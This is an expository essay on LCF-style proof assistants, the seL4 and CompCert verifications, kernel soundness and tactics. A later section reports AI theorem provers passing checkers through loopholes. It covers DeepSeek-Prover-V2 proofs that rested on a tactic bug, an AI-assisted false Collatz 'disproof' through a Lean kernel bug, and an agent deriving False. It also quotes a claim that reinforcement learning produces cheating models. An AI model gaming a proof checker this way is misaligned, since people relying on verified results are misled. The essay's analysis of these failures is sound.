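# LCF-style proof assistants and the large verifications they made possible

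## What a proof assistant does and what seL4 and CompCert proved

A proof assistant is a program that lets a person build a formal proof and checks every step. Each line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so a program can check it without understanding the subject. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk's *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* describes a range of proof assistants, from checkers that need a human to supply every detail to powerful automatic provers that work under some human guidance.

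Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and Coq (Rocq since 2025) are among the best-known proof assistants. All three descend from LCF, a 1970s system, and people call them LCF-style because only a small core of the program, its kernel, can create or accept a theorem. Coq is LCF-style in the wider sense that a small kernel checks what untrusted code proposes. In the 2000s two projects used these tools on software of practical size. A group at the Australian research institute NICTA verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, in Isabelle/HOL. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute INRIA verified CompCert, a C compiler, in Coq.

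### A three-line program and its specification

```
w = 0;
if (b > a)
    w = 1;
```

This program compares two whole numbers and records in `w` which is the larger, with 0 standing for `a` and 1 for `b`. A specification is the formal statement of what a system should do. Here it could be

$$(w = 0 \land a \ge b)\ \lor\ (w = 1 \land b \ge a).$$

When the two numbers are equal, the specification permits either answer.

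The proof has two cases. If b > a, the third line runs and w ends at 1. Since b > a implies b ≥ a, the right half of the specification holds. If b > a is false, w stays 0 and a ≥ b follows, so the left half holds. In a proof assistant, the user has to supply the rule that a ≥ b follows when b > a is false. This rule is correct for whole numbers but fails for floating-point numbers, which include a special value, "not a number", that makes every such comparison false. If b has that value, the program sets w to 0 even though a ≥ b is false.

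Functional correctness means that an implementation always behaves as specified. The two-case argument covers all of the about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers, which would take more than five hundred years to test at a billion pairs per second.

Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) point out in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that "proof" here can mean either the formal derivation from axioms or the code that a user writes to make the machine find that derivation. This code is usually called a proof script.

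A proof does not protect against a bad specification. If the author had written only "w is 0 or 1", a program with just the first line would satisfy it.

### Refinement, semantic preservation and the trusted base

The specification above allows more than the program does, since the program always returns 0 for equal numbers. This is normal in refinement, a proved relation in which the more abstract system allows every behaviour of the concrete one. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) give the example of their scheduler, the part of an operating-system kernel that decides which thread runs next. Their abstract specification requires only that the scheduler pick some runnable thread or the idle thread. A more detailed specification narrows this to a priority-based round-robin order.

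They prove refinement with a technique called forward simulation. The person doing the proof chooses a relation R between concrete and abstract states. Whenever R relates a concrete state s to an abstract state σ, and the concrete system can step from s to s′, there must be an abstract step from σ to some σ′ such that R relates s′ to σ′. If the same R works for every kind of step, the two systems' states stay related through runs of any length. Any property of the form "if P holds before, Q holds after" that is proved about the simple abstract system then also holds for the complicated concrete one, though Klein and colleagues note that some security properties do not fit that form.

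A compiler raises a similar problem. It turns a source program S into compiled code C, and the hope is that C does what S means. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), counts as behaviour whether a program terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong" (performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array), together with the trace of its input and output. The value of `w` in the three-line program therefore matters only once the program prints it or otherwise lets it affect what the outside world can see. Writing S ⇓ B for "S executes with behaviour B", the strictest requirement would be that S and C have exactly the same behaviours:

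$$\forall B,\quad S \Downarrow B \iff C \Downarrow B.$$

Real compilers violate this for good reasons. The C language leaves some choices open, such as the order in which parts of an expression run, and the compiler picks one. It may also delete a division whose result nobody uses, and with it a possible division by zero, so that C is safe where S was not. Leroy therefore relaxes the requirement:

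$$S\ \text{safe} \implies (\forall B,\quad C \Downarrow B \implies S \Downarrow B).$$

If the source program cannot go wrong, everything the compiled code does is something the source program could have done. This is semantic preservation, and it has the same shape as refinement, with the source program in the abstract role. CompCert's proof uses a version that looks like the converse:

$$\forall B \notin \text{Wrong},\quad S \Downarrow B \implies C \Downarrow B.$$

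The two agree when both languages and the environment are deterministic, because each program then has exactly one behaviour. If C has the behaviour of S, it can have no other. Leroy prefers the last form because a proof can follow the source program's execution step by step.

The trusted base of a verification is everything that has not been proved but must be right for the result to hold. If someone proves the three-line program correct and runs it on a laptop, the result still depends on the specification, the formal account of what `if` and `=` mean in C, the compiler, the processor, and the kernel of the proof assistant.

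### Two logics

Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 use higher-order logic, which Paulson and colleagues explain as a predicate calculus with types, including types for functions and for truth values. Elementary logic allows claims about every number x, and higher-order logic also allows claims about every function f or every property P. Mike Gordon, who built the first HOL system at Cambridge, needed this for circuits. His paper *From LCF to HOL* describes a signal on a wire as a function from time to values and a device as a relation between signals, so a claim about all inputs of a device is a claim about all functions of some kind. The logic is classical, so "b > a or not b > a" needs no argument. Statements and proofs are separate, and the system need not store a proof once it has the theorem.

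In Coq's logic, the calculus of inductive constructions, a statement is a type, just as "integer" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Harrison and colleagues use "p implies p" as their example. Its proof is the function λH : p. H, which takes a proof H of p and returns it unchanged. Coq checks a proof by checking that the value has the type it claims, and keeps the value, called the proof term, so that it can be checked again later. The logic is constructive, so it does not assume "p or not p" for every p, and a user must either show which of the two holds or add the principle as an axiom. The three-line program does not need the axiom, because a simple procedure decides b > a for whole numbers. Types can also mention values, so "list of length n" is a type, and Leroy occasionally uses this to attach logical conditions to data structures.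 Functions in Coq are programs as well as mathematical objects, and the verified parts of CompCert are such functions.

### The family tree

LCF stands for Logic for Computable Functions, a logic that Dana Scott devised in 1969 for reasoning about recursive programs. Robin Milner built a proof checker for it at Stanford in 1972. Paulson (2025) notes in *50 years of proof assistants* that this system gave the family its name but was not LCF-style itself. According to Gordon, the system kept whole proofs in memory and ran out of room, and users could not easily extend its fixed set of commands. Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and set out to fix both problems. Edinburgh LCF, first announced in 1975, had a protected type of theorems and a new programming language, ML, for writing proof procedures. Its manual came out in 1979.

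Lawrence Paulson completed Cambridge LCF around 1985 after much joint work with Gérard Huet. Few people used it because few liked its logic, but its code was more influential. The code included an ML compiler about twenty times faster than the Edinburgh interpreter. In *Memories*, Paulson (2022) traces two later projects to this code: Gordon's HOL and Huet's early experiments with the calculus of constructions, which eventually became Coq.

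```
Stanford LCF (1972)
└─ Edinburgh LCF (announced 1975, manual 1979)
   ├─ Cambridge LCF (about 1985)
   │  ├─ HOL (1986) ─ HOL88 (1988) ─ HOL90 (about 1990) ─ hol98 ─ HOL4
   │  └─ experiments with the calculus of constructions ─ Coq ─ Rocq (2025)
   └─ Isabelle (1986) ─ Isabelle/HOL (1991 or 1993)
```

The tree is simplified. HOL Light and ProofPower are further branches of the HOL family, as UNSW's *HOL* slides record, and Coq's logic owes little to LCF's. Paulson began Isabelle as an LCF-style assistant for a single logic, Per Martin-Löf's constructive type theory, and it grew into a framework for many logics. Paulson and colleagues recount that it could not at first handle higher-order logic because its notation for rules could not refer to implicit types. Paulson dates the first release of Isabelle/HOL to 1991 and credits it mainly to Tobias Nipkow; another chronology gives 1993.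 Coq has since been renamed Rocq, and CompCert's release notes mention Coq 8.20 in December 2024 and Rocq 9.0 in September 2025. "Coq" remains the natural name for work done under that name.

Paulson recalls that in 1985 these systems had no negative numbers and no decimal notation, so a user could not write 2 + 2 = 4. Anyone who wanted to prove the three-line program correct for a = −1 would have had to construct the integers first.

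### The two theorems

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that keeps only basic services such as threads, address spaces and message passing and leaves device drivers to run outside it as ordinary programs. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. Klein and colleagues described it in Isabelle/HOL as three state machines: the abstract specification M_A, which says what each system call does; an executable specification M_E, which adds the data structures and algorithms; and M_C, the C code itself under a formal semantics of C. They proved that M_E refines M_A and that M_C refines M_E. Refinement is transitive, so M_C refines M_A, and the C code does nothing that the abstract specification forbids. The proof also establishes that the code always has defined behaviour. Under the project's assumptions, then, the microkernel never crashes or follows a null pointer,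 and every system call returns. User programs appear in the model as arbitrary changes to whatever a user can reach, which means that the theorem covers malicious programs along with buggy ones.

CompCert's theorem came in two stages. In *Formal Certification of a Compiler Back-end* (2006), Leroy proved semantic preservation for what he called one half of the programme, the translation from Cminor, a simple C-like intermediate language, to PowerPC assembly code. By 2009 he and his colleagues had added the front half, extending the theorem to all 14 passes from Clight, a large subset of C, down to PowerPC assembly. Under the theorem, if the compiler succeeds in translating a source program S into code C, and S executes with a behaviour B that is not a case of going wrong, then C also executes with behaviour B. This rules out wrong code produced without an error message, but it doesn't guarantee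 that the compiler will accept any given program. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejects every program would satisfy the theorem, so testing is needed to show whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

Both proofs rest on assumptions. The 2009 seL4 proof assumes that the C compiler, assembly code and hardware are correct, and it does not cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code or cache management. It also takes the specification as given, and Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say it proves that the code and specification have the same bugs. They answer that the specification, when written in the same notation, is a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about. For CompCert, Leroy lists what must be trusted: the formal semantics of Clight and PowerPC assembly, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Coq functions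 into a runnable compiler, and Coq itself. He worries most about the semantics and least about Coq.

Experience suggests that the boundary is in the right place. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, while developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including start-up code and assumptions about hardware. However, the project is judging its own work, and some of the unverified parts, such as multicore support, are probably harder to write. For CompCert there is outside evidence. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, as quoted by the seL4 project, reports that as of early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which no wrong-code errors could be found, after about six CPU-years of testing CompCert.

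Both projects have since extended what their proofs cover. Some configurations of seL4 now have a proof down to the binary code, so the C compiler no longer has to be trusted. CompCert gained a verified parser in 2014 and now accepts almost all of the 2011 C standard. In March 2026 it passed qualification for avionics software on the ATR 42/72 aircraft.

Compiler and kernel verification were not new. The first compiler proof, for arithmetic expressions, appeared in 1967, and a machine-checked one followed in 1972. The UCLA Secure Unix project tried to verify an operating-system kernel by refinement in the late 1970s but completed only a fifth of its proofs. In 2009, Leroy called his tools "very far from perfect" but "good enough to achieve the goal". Remarks like this suggest that seL4 and CompCert became possible mainly because proof assistants had matured, rather than because of new theory.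 But the people, the money and the careful design of the two programs may have mattered as much. The question bears on AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If kernel and compiler verification had to wait for better tools, alignment may be waiting for them too. It may also lack something that no proof assistant supplies, such as a specification that people know how to write.

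## The small kernel and why a theorem can be trusted

In an LCF-style system, a theorem is a value in a running program, like a number or a string. The kernel must ensure that only the rules of the logic can produce such a value. Robin Milner did this with abstract types, a feature of ML that lets a programmer declare a type, hide how its values are stored, and publish a fixed list of functions as the only way to make them. Paulson and colleagues give the example of a dictionary, which other code can search and update only through its published functions, however the entries are stored. Milner declared an abstract type of theorems, `thm`, whose functions are the inference rules of the logic. ML checks types before it evaluates anything, so code that tries to make a `thm` any other way never runs.

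### A kernel with three rules

The following is a complete kernel for a logic with only variables and implication, written in OCaml, a descendant of ML.

```
type form = Var of string | Imp of form * form

module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val assume    : form -> thm
  val discharge : form -> thm -> thm
  val mp        : thm -> thm -> thm
  val dest      : thm -> form list * form
end = struct
  type thm = Thm of form list * form
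  let assume p = Thm ([p], p)
  let discharge p (Thm (hs, q)) =
    Thm (List.filter (fun h -> h <> p) hs, Imp (p, q))
  let mp (Thm (hs, f)) (Thm (gs, p)) =
    match f with
    | Imp (a, q) when a = p -> Thm (hs @ gs, q)
    | _ -> failwith "mp"
  let dest (Thm (hs, q)) = (hs, q)
end
```

A theorem here is a list of hypotheses with a conclusion, which logicians write Γ ⊢ q. The three rules are

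$$\frac{}{\{p\}\vdash p}\ \text{assume}\qquad \frac{\Gamma\vdash q}{\Gamma\setminus\{p\}\vdash p\to q}\ \text{discharge}\qquad \frac{\Gamma\vdash p\to q\quad \Delta\vdash p}{\Gamma\cup\Delta\vdash q}\ \text{modus ponens}$$

The rest of the program sees only the lines between `sig` and the first `end`. They give the name of the type `thm` but not its constructor `Thm`. The function `dest` lets anyone read a theorem, which is harmless. The proof of "p implies p" takes two calls:

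```
let p   = Var "p"
let th1 = Kernel.assume p          (* p ⊢ p   *)
let th2 = Kernel.discharge p th1   (* ⊢ p → p *)
```

A forger would like to skip the work and announce p with no hypotheses at all:

```
let fake = Kernel.Thm ([], Var "p")
Error: Unbound constructor Kernel.Thm
```

Writing the bare pair `([], Var "p")` doesn't help either, because a pair is not a `Kernel.thm`, so no rule accepts it as a premise. The call `Kernel.mp th1 th1` passes the type checker but stops with an error when it runs, because p is not an implication.

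The types only prevent code outside the kernel from making theorems without using its rules. The code inside the kernel still has to implement the logic correctly. Here a reader can check in a few minutes that p follows from p and that neither of the other two rules leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Every `thm` comes from finitely many calls to these rules, so every `thm` is true. If the kernel lacked the test `when a = p`, however, `Kernel.mp th2 th2` would return ⊢ p, and since p could be any formula, everything would be provable. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in pure mathematics, uses the term "soundness bug" for a kernel error that lets someone prove a false statement. In practice people demonstrate such a bug by proving the proposition False, from which every other statement follows.

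Nobody wants to write long proofs with three rules, and nobody has to. Harrison and colleagues show how a user can add a rule without touching the kernel. Their example turns Γ ⊢ p → q into Γ, p ⊢ q:

```
let undisch th =
  match Kernel.dest th with
  | (_, Imp (p, _)) -> Kernel.mp th (Kernel.assume p)
  | _ -> failwith "undisch"
```

If the user makes a mistake in such a function, it may fail or return a true theorem other than the intended one, but it cannot return a false theorem. The same holds for programs of any size that search for proofs, including the tactics that users of these systems mostly work with. Developers can therefore add any amount of automation to an LCF-style assistant without adding to the code that must be trusted. The design was in print by 1979, thirty years before the seL4 proof, so any progress proof assistants made in between was mostly in what people built around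 the kernel.

Isabelle applies Milner's device to a small framework logic with its own "implies" and "for all". Its `thm` type encodes this framework, and the rules of higher-order logic are statements in it. Modus ponens is therefore a template that the kernel fills in, whereas in HOL4 it is an ML function. Paulson and colleagues explain that coding dozens of rules by hand is tedious and error-prone. The drawback of Isabelle's approach is that a user of Isabelle/HOL has to trust the axioms that set up higher-order logic as well as the kernel's code.

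### Throwing proofs away

The value `th2` contains an empty list and a formula. It has no record of `th1` or of the calls that produced `th2`, and once nothing else refers to `th1`, its memory can be reused. Even after a proof of a million steps, only the final theorem needs to stay in memory. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) quotes Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer erasing the early steps of a proof from a small blackboard to make room for later ones.

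In the 1970s, memory determined whether large proofs were possible at all. The machine that ran Stanford LCF could address little more than 1 MB, and dozens of researchers shared it. More memory hasn't solved the problem, because proofs have grown too. In *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, Paulson (2012) complains that proofs still take up too much room on machines with 10,000 times the memory of 1975. By 2022 Paulson's own machine had 32 GB, which he used to run six automatic provers alongside Isabelle and to load large libraries.

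The drawback is that the user has nothing to show a sceptic. Anyone who doubts a theorem can rerun the proof script, but must still trust the same kernel.

### Coq keeps the proof

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn had taken a different approach in 1967 and 1968 with Automath, a language in which a proof is an object that one can write down and keep. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk later named the de Bruijn criterion after him. A proof assistant meets this criterion if it stores the full low-level proof so that a small independent program can check it. A sceptic who writes that program needs to trust only the logic and their own code.

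Coq satisfies the criterion. Its user might prove the same small theorem like this:

```
Theorem refl : forall p : Prop, p -> p.
Proof. intros p H. exact H. Qed.
```

The commands after `Proof` are tactics, which build the proof term `fun (p : Prop) (H : p) => H`. At `Qed`, the kernel checks that this term's type matches the statement. The rules of the toy kernel all reappear in another form. A hypothesis is a variable, discharging it means forming a function, and modus ponens means applying a function.

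Whether this makes Coq LCF-style depends on which features of LCF one considers essential. Coq's tactics, introduced in version 4.10 in 1989, follow LCF's model. A small kernel checks whatever they produce, and as a participant in the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* points out, the tactics have never been part of the trusted base. But Coq's guarantee comes from checking a finished proof object, whereas LCF's comes from restricting which code can create a theorem. Paulson insists on this distinction. He regards the LCF architecture as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, and says it has nothing to do with treating propositions as types.

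Coq proof terms can get large, and one of the many ways users keep them small is to let the kernel compute. To prove 2 + 3 = 5, a HOL system chains together theorems about addition, whereas Coq's kernel can evaluate both sides and check that they agree, so the proof term is a single step. The kernel needs an evaluator to do this, and the evaluator must be fast if the computations are long. Benjamin Grégoire and Xavier Leroy built a bytecode machine for it, and native-code compilation came later.

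Kernels differ a lot in size. HOL Light's is a few hundred lines of OCaml. The prover Milawa has a small kernel somewhat like LCF's, with about 2,000 lines of Lisp, according to Myreen's *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (2019). Coq's is many times larger than HOL Light's because it also handles evaluation, data types and modules.

### Definitions and axioms

A useful theory needs new concepts, and every new concept is a chance to introduce a contradiction. Suppose a user wants a function f on the natural numbers and adds the axiom

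$$\forall n.\ f(n) = f(n) + 1.$$

The equation f(n) = f(n) + 1 looks like a recursive definition, but subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1. If a user adds the equation as an axiom, the kernel will certify any statement, even though it follows every rule correctly.

HOL discourages axioms and offers a definition principle instead. The user picks a new constant c and a term t with no free variables, and the kernel adds the theorem c = t. This is safe because c only abbreviates t. Any proof that mentions c could be rewritten with t in its place, so every statement without c that is provable with the definition was already provable without it. Logicians call such an extension conservative. The constant must be new because otherwise it could be defined once as 0 and again as 1. The term must have no free variables because a theorem c = x, with x free, would yield both c = 0 and c = 1 by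 substitution. HOL also lets users define new types, each of which must correspond one to one with a non-empty part of an existing type. For a recursive function, a program outside the kernel must prove that a function satisfying the equations exists before it can offer them as theorems, and it would fail for the f above.

In Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, code outside the kernel also constructs data types such as lists and trees from existing types and proves their properties. Coq instead builds support for data types into its kernel. When a user declares one, the kernel checks that the declaration is safe and supplies the induction principle. This is more convenient, but it adds complicated code to the kernel, where errors do the most damage.

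### What a kernel does not guarantee

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that a successful check establishes the proposition as someone encoded it, relative to the kernel, the definitions, the imported results and the axioms. Paulson worries most about the encoding. In mathematics the definitions are mostly given, but in verification someone has to invent them, and he complains of security proofs in which people chose the model to get the result they wanted.

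All of these systems allow axioms, and a kernel cannot distinguish sound axioms from unsound ones. Coq's kernel accepts any well-typed axiom, so a user can assume False and continue proving theorems. The defence is to track which assumptions each theorem depends on. Coq has a command that lists them, though the forum thread warns that it can go wrong with modules and recommends `coqchk`, a separate checking program.

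Isabelle also lets trusted outside programs, which it calls oracles, create theorems directly. For example, if a model checker reports that a circuit has no bad state, Isabelle records the claim as a theorem. In his 2012 talk, Paulson called this a break with LCF, and added that ordinary proofs never use oracles and that Isabelle tracks every theorem that depends on one.

### Bugs in kernels

Kernels are programs, and they have had bugs. In 2015 Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot used one such bug to prove False in Coq. The bytecode machine confused the constructors of any data type that had more than 255 of them. It could therefore evaluate two different values to the same result, which the kernel accepted without checking.

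Isabelle's best-known soundness bug involved circular definitions. Isabelle lets a user declare a constant first and define it later, and checks that definitions are not circular. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that the check missed circles that pass through a type. For example, a user could declare a truth value c, define a type T whose elements are the members of the set {True, c}, and then define c to mean "T has two different elements". If c is true, the set is {True}, so T has one element and c is false. If c is false, the set is {True, False}, so T has two elements and c is true. Isabelle accepted these definitions, which made it possible to prove False without adding any axioms. The developers have since fixed the check. Bugs like this one did little to shake confidence in the seL4 proof because someone proving facts about a scheduler is very unlikely to write such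 a definition by accident.

The implementation language is another weak point. OCaml has a function, `Obj.magic`, that makes the type checker accept any value at any type. With its help the forgery from the toy kernel goes through:

```
let fake : Kernel.thm = Obj.magic ([], Var "p")
```

OCaml happens to store the pair and the theorem in the same way, so the rules will accept `fake` like any other theorem. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, has complained that HOL Light has a safe kernel in an unsafe language. In a 2016 message that Ken Kubota quotes, he also wrote that no LCF-style prover had been completely correct in decades, and that anyone whose work depends on a prover being completely correct should reconsider.

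*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) gives three ways to answer a doubt about a kernel: keeping it small enough to read, checking the proof again with an independent program, or proving the kernel itself correct.

Proving a kernel correct is itself a large verification, and it has been done. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) carries such a proof down to machine code. It shows that Milawa's inference rules are sound, that its Lisp code applies only those rules, and that the underlying Lisp system, about 7,000 processor instructions, runs the code correctly. Candle does the same for HOL Light. Its developers wrote and verified it in HOL4, then used the verified CakeML compiler to carry the result over to the program that runs. The final theorem is that Candle accepts only true statements. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, describes Coq's logic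 inside Coq and proves a type checker for a large part of it correct.

Candle's soundness theorem still depends on HOL4, the system in which it was proved, and nobody has verified HOL4's kernel in this way. The worry is much smaller than before, since a bug in HOL4 matters for Candle only if that one proof happened to trigger it. Logic sets a harder limit, because Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. MetaRocq therefore has to assume that computation in Coq's logic always terminates, a property that would imply consistency.

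### Machine-written proofs

In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor who sells a verified operating system and hides a flaw in the proof, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on screen. He wrote that guarding against this "smacks of paranoia". AI systems that write proofs have made it a practical matter. If a program is rewarded whenever the checker reports success, training will favour whatever passes, including proofs that exploit a loophole, even without any intent to deceive.

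The evidence comes almost entirely from Lean, the proof assistant used in most AI work on formal proof. Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013 (Broekhoff, 2025), and its logic is close to Coq's. The earliest documented cases involved a tactic rather than the kernel. Before Lean 4.20.0, the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a fitting theorem, could report success without producing anything that had passed the kernel's ordinary check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three claimed solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, to this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prints a similar proof. It looks like a proof by induction, but the inductive step tries one tactic after another and finally falls back on `apply?`. Without that fallback, the proof does not compile.

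People then began to find holes in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found one in July 2026 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. The notes for the repaired version (Lean 2026) play down the bug because a hostile program can exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already has more direct ways to cheat, similar to `Obj.magic` in OCaml. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which rechecks the proof against a conservative list of axioms. This bug did not affect comparator.

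On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked on the proofs behind Candle, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which nobody has refuted, says that if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N by 3N + 1, one always reaches 1. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces much of de Moura's account of what went wrong. Lean data types can nest, as when a tree keeps its branches in a list of trees, and to check such a declaration the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If none of the outer type's constructors mentioned one of its parameters, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. An ill-typed expression there could go undetected and be used to derive False. This is the same kind of mistake as leaving `when a = p` out of the toy kernel. Kiran Gopinathan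 reduced the proof to a short derivation of False on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report.

The case was alarming because the disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let through the expression hidden there. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people keep both programs up to date, since the false proof needed a different bug in each. The checkers also have to be developed independently. A third one, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its treatment of data types was ported from the kernel's.

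According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, Lean 4.34.0 later repaired three soundness issues that OpenAI had found by adversarial testing with AI, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to produce two separate proofs of False. In September the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), with a screenshot in which Lean marks an absurdly short proof as checked. The bug was outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up strings. Lean also has a tactic, `native_decide`, that accepts the output of compiled code as proof. Using it adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, and bugs in compiled code have led to proofs of False through it too.

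The holes were in particular lines of code, and developers closed the Collatz one within days of its publication. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, therefore goes too far in treating the summer as the end of the kernel's credibility. Its argument about volume is better. Everyone knew that a short refutation of the Collatz conjecture had to be wrong, so people looked for the error. Nobody would have the same reason to look for a false lemma about page tables somewhere in a million lines of machine-written proof.

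In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. His title still suggests a lesson about what belongs in the kernel. The code that failed in the Collatz case handles data types, which Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 construct outside the kernel, so the same oversight there would have produced an error message rather than a false theorem. This favours the older design, but only weakly so far, because much less AI effort has gone into attacking those systems.

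*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a wager about future soundness bugs in Lean, with the stakes going to charity. Max, one of the bettors, expects AI companies to train heavily on theorem proving because its results are easy to check. He writes that reinforcement learning "consistently produces models that cheat", and he expects them to cheat in Lean too. He thinks this may have happened already, since it is unclear whether OpenAI set out to find all the bugs it reported.

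## Tactics and proof languages

A kernel's rules work forwards, deriving new theorems from existing ones. People mostly look for proofs backwards, starting with the statement they want to prove, the goal, and asking what would be enough to prove it. Milner's tactics let a user work backwards from the goal while the kernel still builds every theorem forwards.

### A tactic and its validation

A goal has the same two parts as a theorem, a list of assumptions and a conclusion, but nobody has proved it yet. Gordon (2015), in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*, defines a tactic as a function that takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals together with a second function, which turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. Milner called this second function the validation. For the toy kernel the types are

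```
type goal   = form list * form
type tactic = goal -> goal list * (Kernel.thm list -> Kernel.thm)
```

A theorem Δ ⊢ q achieves the goal (Γ, g) if q is g and every hypothesis in Δ also appears in Γ. A tactic is valid if its validation, given theorems that achieve the subgoals, always returns a theorem that achieves the goal. When the list of subgoals is empty, the tactic has solved the goal, and the validation must produce the theorem from an empty list of theorems.

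To prove "A and B implies B and A", we first add three rules to the toy kernel, which has no "and". The rule `conj` combines Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q into Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ p ∧ q, `conjunct1` takes Γ ⊢ p ∧ q to Γ ⊢ p, and `conjunct2` takes it to Γ ⊢ q. Four tactics are then enough for the proof. The sign ⊢? marks a goal.

| Tactic | Goal | Subgoals | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `disch_tac` | Γ ⊢? p → q | Γ, p ⊢? q | `discharge p` |
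| `conj_tac` | Γ ⊢? p ∧ q | Γ ⊢? p and Γ ⊢? q | `conj` |
| `left_tac` | Γ ⊢? p, with some p ∧ q in Γ | none | `conjunct1` of the assumption |
| `right_tac` | Γ ⊢? q, with some p ∧ q in Γ | none | `conjunct2` of the assumption |

The user applies them in turn, and these goals remain after each step:

```
(start)      ⊢? A ∧ B → B ∧ A
disch_tac    A ∧ B ⊢? B ∧ A
conj_tac     A ∧ B ⊢? B   and   A ∧ B ⊢? A
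right_tac    A ∧ B ⊢? A
left_tac     (none)
```

At this point the kernel has proved nothing. The theorem appears when the validations run, with the last steps first:

```
let ab  = And (Var "A", Var "B")
let th1 = Kernel.conjunct2 (Kernel.assume ab)   (* A ∧ B ⊢ B       *)
let th2 = Kernel.conjunct1 (Kernel.assume ab)   (* A ∧ B ⊢ A       *)
let th3 = Kernel.conj th1 th2                   (* A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A   *)
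let th4 = Kernel.discharge ab th3               (* ⊢ A ∧ B → B ∧ A *)
```

Early users of Edinburgh LCF ran the validations by hand. Stanford LCF had no validations, so its users had to trust the commands that split goals.

### Tacticals

Tactics are ordinary values in ML, so functions can combine them. Milner called such functions tacticals. `t1 THEN t2` applies t1 and then applies t2 to every subgoal that t1 leaves. `THENL` takes a list instead, with one tactic for each subgoal. `t1 ORELSE t2` tries t1 and falls back on t2 if t1 fails, and `REPEAT t` applies t until it fails. The whole proof above becomes a single tactic:

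```
disch_tac THEN conj_tac THENL [right_tac; left_tac]
```

A less specific version also works:

```
REPEAT (disch_tac ORELSE conj_tac ORELSE left_tac ORELSE right_tac)
```

This tactic selects the proof steps automatically, and it also proves A ∧ B → (B ∧ A) ∧ B. In both cases the tacticals also combine the validations, so the user never has to call them.

A badly written `conj_tac` might reduce B ∧ A to the single subgoal B, with a validation that passes the same theorem to `conj` twice. The user proves B, sees no goals left, and receives ⊢ A ∧ B → B ∧ B, which is a true theorem but not the one they wanted. As Paulson puts it, an invalid tactic wastes the user's time without violating soundness. A tactic that returns no subgoals for any goal is just as easy to write, but its validation still has to get the theorem from the kernel.

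### What Isabelle added

The tactic `right_tac` had to search the assumptions itself because the rule "from p ∧ q infer q" mentions a formula p that does not occur in the goal. Isabelle can leave such a formula as an unknown, written ?p. Applying the rule backwards to the goal B gives the subgoal ?p ∧ B, and matching this subgoal with the assumption A ∧ B sets ?p to A. Finding values for unknowns that make two formulas equal is called unification.

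Subgoals that share an unknown depend on each other. Suppose the assumptions are P(1), P(2) and Q(2), and the goal is that some x satisfies both P and Q. The subgoals are then P(?x) and Q(?x). The assumption P(1) solves the first with ?x = 1, but then Q(1) has no proof. An LCF tactic returns only one result, so the attempt ends there. An Isabelle tactic returns a list of possible results, which the system computes only as it needs them. When the proof of Q(1) fails, the search backtracks to the next result, ?x = 2, and succeeds.

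A single unification in Isabelle can have several answers because unknowns may stand for functions. Paulson and colleagues give the example of making F(3) equal to 3 + 3, where F(x) could be x + x, x + 3, 3 + x or 3 + 3. Backtracking over such choices made automatic proof search much easier to program.

Isabelle also dropped validations. Its proof state is a theorem that the remaining subgoals together imply the original goal. Each tactic step is an inference by the kernel, and the proof is complete when no subgoals remain.

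Coq, whose tactics build proof terms, also had to handle shared unknowns. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of work on large formal proofs, Coq's tactics at one stage passed along extra state that recorded how subgoals depended on each other.

### Ltac and SSReflect

HOL4 users still write their tactics in ML. Coq has had a separate language for this, Ltac, since 2000, so users can define new tactics next to their proofs without touching the OCaml code of the system. Ltac's main feature is pattern matching on goals:

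```
Ltac tidy := repeat match goal with
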